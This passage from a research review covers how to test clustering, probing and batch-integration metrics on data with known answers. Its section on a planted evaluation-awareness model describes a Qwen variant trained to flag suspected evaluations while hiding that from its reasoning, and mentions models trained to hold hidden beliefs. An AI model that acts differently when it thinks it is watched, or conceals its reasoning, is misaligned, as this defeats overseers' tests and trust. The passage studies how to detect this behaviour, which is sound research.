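Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that the methods all find more than two clusters, rather than the exact counts. The counts differ too much between methods to be facts about the data. For the same 750 answers about time, the three counts were 31, 11 and 14.

The last two rows show that the counts depend on the sample as well as the method. Going from 750 to 2,150 answers raised the BIC count from about 17 to 42. Some of the increase may come from the additional models, but BIC tends to find more clusters in a larger sample anyway.

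The last row is also the most favourable to Jiang and colleagues. At equal sample size, HDBSCAN and the eigengap method found only one to three clusters in the original models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to coarser geometry, in which neighbouring groups merge, rather than to a lack of ideas. On the full set of 2,150 answers, some settings gave exactly two clusters, including HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 50 and the eigengap method with a network of 50 neighbours per answer instead of 20.

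The samples of 43 and 15 models have no models in common, and the original study asked for a metaphor "involving time" while the new one asked for a metaphor "about time". Schaeffer and colleagues tested both wordings on the 13 of their models that were still available. HDBSCAN found ten clusters with either wording, but the eigengap count was 13 with the new wording and 8 with the original.

### How the settings change the count

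Schaeffer and colleagues also ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on their own data with different settings. The table gives the median number of clusters over the twelve topics, with the range in brackets. The columns differ in the number of neighbours HDBSCAN uses to judge how dense a region is:

| Minimum cluster size | 1 neighbour | 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 (23–40) | 10 (7–16) |
| 15 | 11.5 (6–17) | 8 (4–11) |
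| 30 | 6 (2–9) | 5 (4–7) |
| 50 | 4 (2–6) | 3.5 (2–5) |

The main analysis used a minimum size of 15 and one neighbour, which gives the most clusters at that size. Only 11% of all runs produced two or fewer clusters, mostly when the minimum size exceeded about 5% of the answers. This supports the claim that two is an unusual result, but a researcher could get almost any number from 3 to 30 by choosing the settings to produce it.

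BIC was no more stable, giving nearly equal scores to solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters on one set of 650 answers. Schaeffer and colleagues considered a single cluster, but only a round one, and they do not report what their methods find in a continuous cloud shaped like the data. Their counts therefore undermine the claim of two clusters but do not show that the answers form 11 or 31 groups.

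### Counting metaphors from the text

The dispute is about how many ideas the models have, and the answers themselves are better evidence of that than their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and name what it compares time to. The 750 answers contained 37 different images. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%.

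These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers, all from five models, listed several metaphors. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and no other image appeared in more than 5.2%.

Even with text labels, one number can hide the pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of images from the shares *p* of the different images:

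effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The 617 single-metaphor answers consist of one dominant image and several rare ones, but they give 1.86. Two equally common images give 2, so the result could easily be mistaken for two clusters.

The answers from the 43 original models were even more concentrated. The river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Only 13 of the 1,995 answers with a single metaphor were about weaving, so weaving answers are unlikely to be the second cluster that some settings produced. However, the 43 models differ from the 25 in the original plot, and weaving may have been more common among those 25.

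A language model assigned nearly all the labels, and no person checked them independently. A separate run, given only the text, matched the labels on whether the river was present for all 100 answers sampled from the new models and for 98 of 100 from the original ones. The number of images also depends on how finely the labels divide them. A coarser scheme could count oceans and tides as rivers, but no reasonable division would produce a second image nearly as common as the river.

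Labels made without the embedding are necessary because the distance between two answers' embeddings is only a rough guide to whether they express the same idea. In a test on 15 prompts, cosine similarity predicted this with a median AUROC of 0.73. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in the embeddings rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

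### Similar answers without two clusters

Rejecting the two clusters does not refute the broader claim that language models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration on rivers, and they reproduced one of the original measurements with their models. The average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805, and Jiang and colleagues had reported that it typically exceeds 0.8. But time was a favourable example for the claim, because it was the least varied of the twelve topics by this measure.

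How surprising such a similarity is depends on the null baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to different prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that because they share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

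In the original study, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate in the stricter baseline, so answering the same question explains much of the apparent similarity, but not all of it.

A human baseline would show whether models are less varied than people, who also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model and 0.657 between answers from about three different people. This comparison makes people look more varied, since one person answering repeatedly would probably vary less than three people. But answers from most pairs of different models were also more alike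 than the human answers, which is better evidence that the models' answers are unusually similar.

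## How are the metrics tested where the right answer is known?

On real data, researchers don't know in advance how a network represents a property or how many groups there are, so they can't tell whether a score is right. They can find out how far to trust a score by computing it on data or models they built themselves. For clustering, *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) requires a useful measure to be high for expert-assigned groupings and lower for other groupings of the same data.

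Random labels, untrained networks and shuffled data test only whether a score stays low when the structure is absent, so a metric that always gave low scores would pass. To check that a score also rises when it should, researchers need cases where the structure is known to be present.

### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

Even a perfect representation may not allow a perfect probe score, because the input may not fully reveal the property. Garg therefore reads each score against two reference points. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from a restricted part of the input, which the researcher chooses before looking at the scores. The ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

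share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

No probe can beat the true ceiling, because the network computes its representation from its input. A probe can fall below the floor if the network has lost some of the restricted information.

To calculate both points exactly, Garg trained small transformers on an artificial problem. Each example contains several studies of one effect, and the network has to estimate the effect's size. Study *i* comes with an estimate and a sampling variance *σᵢ²*, which is large if the study is small or noisy. The true effect also differs from study to study, with a variance *τ²* that the network never sees. The best average gives each study a weight of 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probes predict the logarithm of the total weight:

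T = log Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor uses only the sampling variances, so a score above it is evidence that the representation holds something about τ². Garg compared data like the training data with data in which sampling noise dominated:

| | Like the training data | Mostly sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

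The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom on the noisier data, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.40 does not indicate a failure of the representation. The same raw score can mean different things on different data. An R² of 0.40 is 82% of the headroom on the noisier data but would be only 48% on the first kind.

The networks' own estimates did get worse, with a squared error 2.1 to 2.6 times that of a reference method that knows τ², compared with at most 1.03 times on the original data. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because τ² is harder to infer from noisy studies. The probe scores do not measure whether the networks also made poorer use of what they represented.

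The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can vanish in two ways, and then even a good representation can't score above the floor. First, the property may hardly depend on the hidden variable. If every study has a sampling variance of 10 and τ² lies between 0 and 0.5, each weight lies between 0.095 and 0.1, so the sampling variances nearly determine the total and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Second, the input may reveal too little about the hidden variable. The results of three small studies may differ by chance or because the effect really varies, and no method can tell which, so the ceiling falls towards the floor.

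Garg proves an upper bound for each case. If *Z* is the hidden variable, *O* the restricted input and *X* the rest of the input, then

headroom ≤ E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

*L* is the steepest rate at which *T* changes with *Z*, *M* is the largest total change in *T* that *Z* can cause, and *I* is mutual information in nats. In the experiment, the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08, so the headroom shrank mainly because the noisy studies contained less information about τ².

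Exact values exist only for simulations. For real data, Garg trains several kinds of regressor on the restricted and the full input and uses their held-out R² as estimates. These estimates were close to the exact values in two simulated systems, but they can't be checked this way on real data. If the ceiling is estimated too low, the probe looks better than it is.

Garg also calculated floors for some well-known probes on language models, with the ceiling set to 1. Probes on Llama-2 predict the coordinates of places from their names. Short character sequences in the names already give an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, but the probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between these floors and the ceiling. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest, which is no evidence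 that the models contain a map of the city.

Other probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from the model's representations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes had almost no room to outperform the classifier, and we cannot tell from the scores whether the model represents its users.

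### A language model with planted evaluation awareness

Garg could calculate what could be inferred from the input but could not control what the networks learned. Researchers can also build the property into the model. This is useful for studying evaluation awareness, because even the crossed prompt designs described earlier label prompts as tests or ordinary requests without establishing whether the model recognised them as such. A model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and asking it afterwards whether it recognised the test changes the input.

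*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* introduced a version of the language model Qwen3.5-27B that labels its own prompts. It writes a section sign (§) in its answer when it treats a prompt as an evaluation, but rarely mentions evaluation in its reasoning. The researchers built it in three steps:

1. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about a fictional family of models, called X100, that add the sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They trained Qwen on these documents.
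2. They collected the trained model's answers to benchmark questions and to real user messages. They kept the benchmark answers that contained the sign and the other answers that did not.
3. They had another language model delete all remarks about evaluation or the sign from the reasoning. They then trained Qwen on the edited answers, and to prefer them to the originals.

When a system prompt introduced the model as an X100, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and in 14.8% of its answers to real user messages. Adding a statement that this was not an evaluation cut the MMLU figure to 0.1%. The format of the questions had not changed, so format alone does not produce the sign.

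The sign still captures only one kind of awareness. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that a question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42), but not where Qwen had suspected the user of testing it (−0.09). On HarmBench's harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, rising to 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign with ten linear probes. Four used the difference between prompts that suggest evaluation and prompts that suggest ordinary use. The other six came from Qwen's reasoning, labelled by whether it mentioned a test. The researchers fitted all ten on the original Qwen, so none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC just before the model starts to reason, for the best probe overall and for one of the four contrast probes:

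| Test prompts | Best probe | Contrast probe |
|---|---|---|
| Real user messages | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| Harmful requests with added evaluation cues | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Agent tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. In Garg's terms, the contrast probe scored below the floor, although a researcher who tested it only on BBH would think it excellent. The median of 0.661 also somewhat overstates performance, because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of several positions in the text.

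On the agent tasks, the same contrast direction predicted the sign no better than chance, but pushing the representations along it at six layers raised the share of answers with the sign from 4.8% to 45.7%. Pushing them the opposite way lowered the share to zero. A direction can therefore affect a behaviour without predicting well when that behaviour will occur.

The researchers consider this an easy test, because the model relies on obvious cues and openly signals when it recognizes an evaluation. But it may be harder than real use in one respect, because the probes were fitted on the original Qwen and training may have since moved the representation of evaluation. Probes fitted on the final model might have done better.

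### When a linear probe misses a linear concept

A probe can also fail because it is linear, even if the network stores every concept along its own straight direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separate these two ideas. They write a representation as

y = Wz

where *z* lists how strongly each concept is present and each column of *W* is one concept's direction. If there are more concepts than entries in *y*, the directions have to overlap, and a weighted sum of the entries may no longer isolate one concept.

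An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows the problem. Let the concepts' directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with at most two concepts present at a time and no negative amounts. In the training data, the first concept occurs only together with the second, at (1, 1), and the examples without it combine the second and third, at (−1, 0). The linear probe with the smallest weights that separates these points computes 2*y₁* + *y₂* and classifies the first concept as present when the result is above 0.5. For a new example that combines the first and third concepts, at (0, −1), the result is −1, so the probe classifies the first concept as absent, although no other permitted combination of concepts produces that point.

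More training data would not fully fix this probe. Half a unit of the first concept plus one unit of the second gives (0.5, 1), and half a unit of the first plus one unit of the third gives (−0.5, −1). The midpoint of these two points is (0, 0), where no concept is present. A linear probe's output at the midpoint is the average of its outputs at the two points, so it cannot classify the first concept as present at both points and absent at the midpoint.

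A nonlinear method can exploit the fact that few concepts are present at once. Sparse coding searches, separately for each representation, for the amounts *h* that minimise

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term measures how badly the chosen concepts rebuild the representation, and the second penalises using large amounts of them in total, which favours explanations with few concepts. If 100 of a million concepts are present, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions.

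In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a linear probe and sparse coding on combinations of concepts withheld from training. With up to 500 concepts, the linear probe was right 83% of the time and sparse coding 92%. When given the true directions, sparse coding reached about 97% even with 10,000 concepts, so the representations still contained the information. But with that many concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well from data, and it did worse than the linear probe.

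Nobody knows how often this happens in real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%, but neither those tasks nor any public benchmark of ordinary text includes withheld combinations. The effect could partly explain results in earlier sections, such as truth probes that fail on negated statements or new subjects. Such failures are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a general representation of truth.

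### Simulated cells with known batches

Clustering scores can be tested on data where the degree of batch mixing is known. Rautenstrauch and Ohler exposed the nearest-cluster problem with simulated batches that mix only in pairs. In April 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* extended such tests to batches of unequal composition, cell types missing from some batches, and clusters of different shapes, testing each difficulty separately.

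The project's code page, tastanlab's *sBEE*, shows a scenario that compares a new score with four existing ones: the silhouette, iLISI, kBET and graph connectivity. iLISI is the inverse Simpson's index of the batches around each cell. kBET tests whether the batches near a cell occur in the expected proportions, and graph connectivity checks whether cells of the same type remain linked.

These scores can give conflicting results when batches of unequal size are perfectly mixed. Suppose 900 cells come from one laboratory and 100 from another, all of one type and completely mixed. A typical neighbourhood is then 90% one batch and 10% the other, which gives an inverse Simpson's index of 1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22. That is close to 1, the value for no mixing, and far from the maximum of 2. A test that compares neighbourhoods with the expected 90–10 split would detect no problem.

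Missing cell types cause a different error. If a type occurs in only one batch, its cells should have neighbours from that batch alone, but a score that rewards mixing penalises this. *Omics data integration in computational biology* points out that two data sets with no cell types in common should not mix at all.

The scores also disagree on real cells. In *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, iLISI and kBET, which both use neighbourhoods, generally agreed better with each other, while ARI and the silhouette, which use larger-scale structure, could give very different results. A simulation, unlike real data, can show which score is right in such a case.

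The new score, sBEE, combines two measurements for each cell. According to the scib-metrics documentation page *scib_metrics.sbee*, one compares the cell's distance to cells of its type in its own batch with its distance to cells of that type in other batches, and the other measures the mix of batches in its neighbourhood. sBEE is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. For example, values of 1 and 0.2 give 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. The April study found sBEE stable across its scenarios, but sBEE's designers had developed the score from failures they saw in those scenarios, so scenarios designed by others would be a stronger test.

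*All benchmarks*, from Open Problems, a platform that compares methods for single-cell analysis, adds known answers to tests on real data by running control methods alongside the real ones. It rescales every metric so that the worst control scores 0 and the best scores 1, which is Garg's calculation with controls in place of the floor and ceiling. In a related benchmark on the platform, the controls include an artificial "perfect" integration and a random shuffle.

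### Do the labels form clusters at all?

Label-agreement scores treat class labels as the known answer, but a class does not always form a single, separate cluster. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) illustrates how a class may consist of two distant groups and how two classes may share one dense cloud. *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from photographs, where buses and cars may form separate clusters within the class "vehicle", while leopards and cheetahs may overlap.

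When the labels don't match the real clusters, an algorithm that finds those clusters and one that finds nothing both get low scores, so the benchmark cannot rank them. Maps of embeddings have the same problem. In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) warn that researchers often grade a map by how well it separates the classes, even though the classes may not have been separate in the original data.

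A probe cannot show whether the labels form clusters. A line can perfectly separate two classes that touch inside a single cloud, so a probe would score 100% where a clustering algorithm correctly finds one group. The silhouette of the labelled classes is a more direct test, but it isn't comparable between data sets, because all distances tend to grow by a similar amount in high-dimensional data. If a point's average distance is 1 to its own class and 2 to the nearest other class, its silhouette is 0.5. Adding 10 to both distances lowers it to 1/12, or about 0.08, although they still differ by 1.

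Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues therefore require a comparable measure to ignore four things: the number of points, a constant added to all distances, the number of classes, and the measure's natural range. To remove the effect of an added constant, they replace distances with ratios of exponentials. For distances *a* and *b*, one such ratio is

e^b / (e^a + e^b)

The value is 0.73 both for distances of 1 and 2 and for distances of 11 and 12, because the added 10 cancels. Adjusted versions of six common measures, including the silhouette, gave more accurate assessments of the labels of benchmark data sets than the originals did.

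This result needs some caution, because the true answer was not known for the real data sets either. The study ran many clustering algorithms on each data set and used their combined agreement with the labels as a substitute. If all the algorithms miss clusters of an unusual shape, the labels will wrongly be scored as bad.

In artificial data, the correct groups are known because the data are generated from them. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* generated 16,177 data sets, clustered them with eight algorithms, and used the results to compare 26 measures of cluster quality. But whoever writes the generator decides what counts as a cluster, which favors measures based on the same definition.

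### Does planted structure resemble the real thing?

The main objection to all these tests is that ordinary training may produce something quite different from what researchers plant. Garg's transformers had fewer than 800,000 parameters and one hidden variable to infer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues assumed that representations are exact sums of concept directions. The model that writes § learned to do so from fictional documents and was made from one base model with one training recipe. In single-cell biology, comparisons of integration methods have given substantially different results on simulated and real data.

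Some tests make only part of the setup artificial. SVG-World pairs computer-drawn scenes with encoders that people use in practice. Braun's contamination study used models whose developers had added a random half of a benchmark to the training data, so the exposed questions were known, even though the questions and the training were ordinary.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour that builds on something the model already does. An earlier model with planted evaluation awareness added type hints to its Python code whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and it had learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as a test. The § model responds to cues that the original Qwen often mentioned unprompted, and not only in programming tasks. This makes the test more realistic but gives researchers less control over what the sign means.

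Success on a planted property is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. The lie detectors that Cooney tested worked well on many models instructed to lie, but most did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Failure on a planted property is more informative if another method can succeed on the same data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had such a comparison in sparse coding with the true directions, and Garg had the exact ceiling. None of the ten probes in the test with § provides such a comparison, because none learned from the sign. Their low scores show that these probes are unreliable detectors, but not how much a better probe could have read from the same representations.
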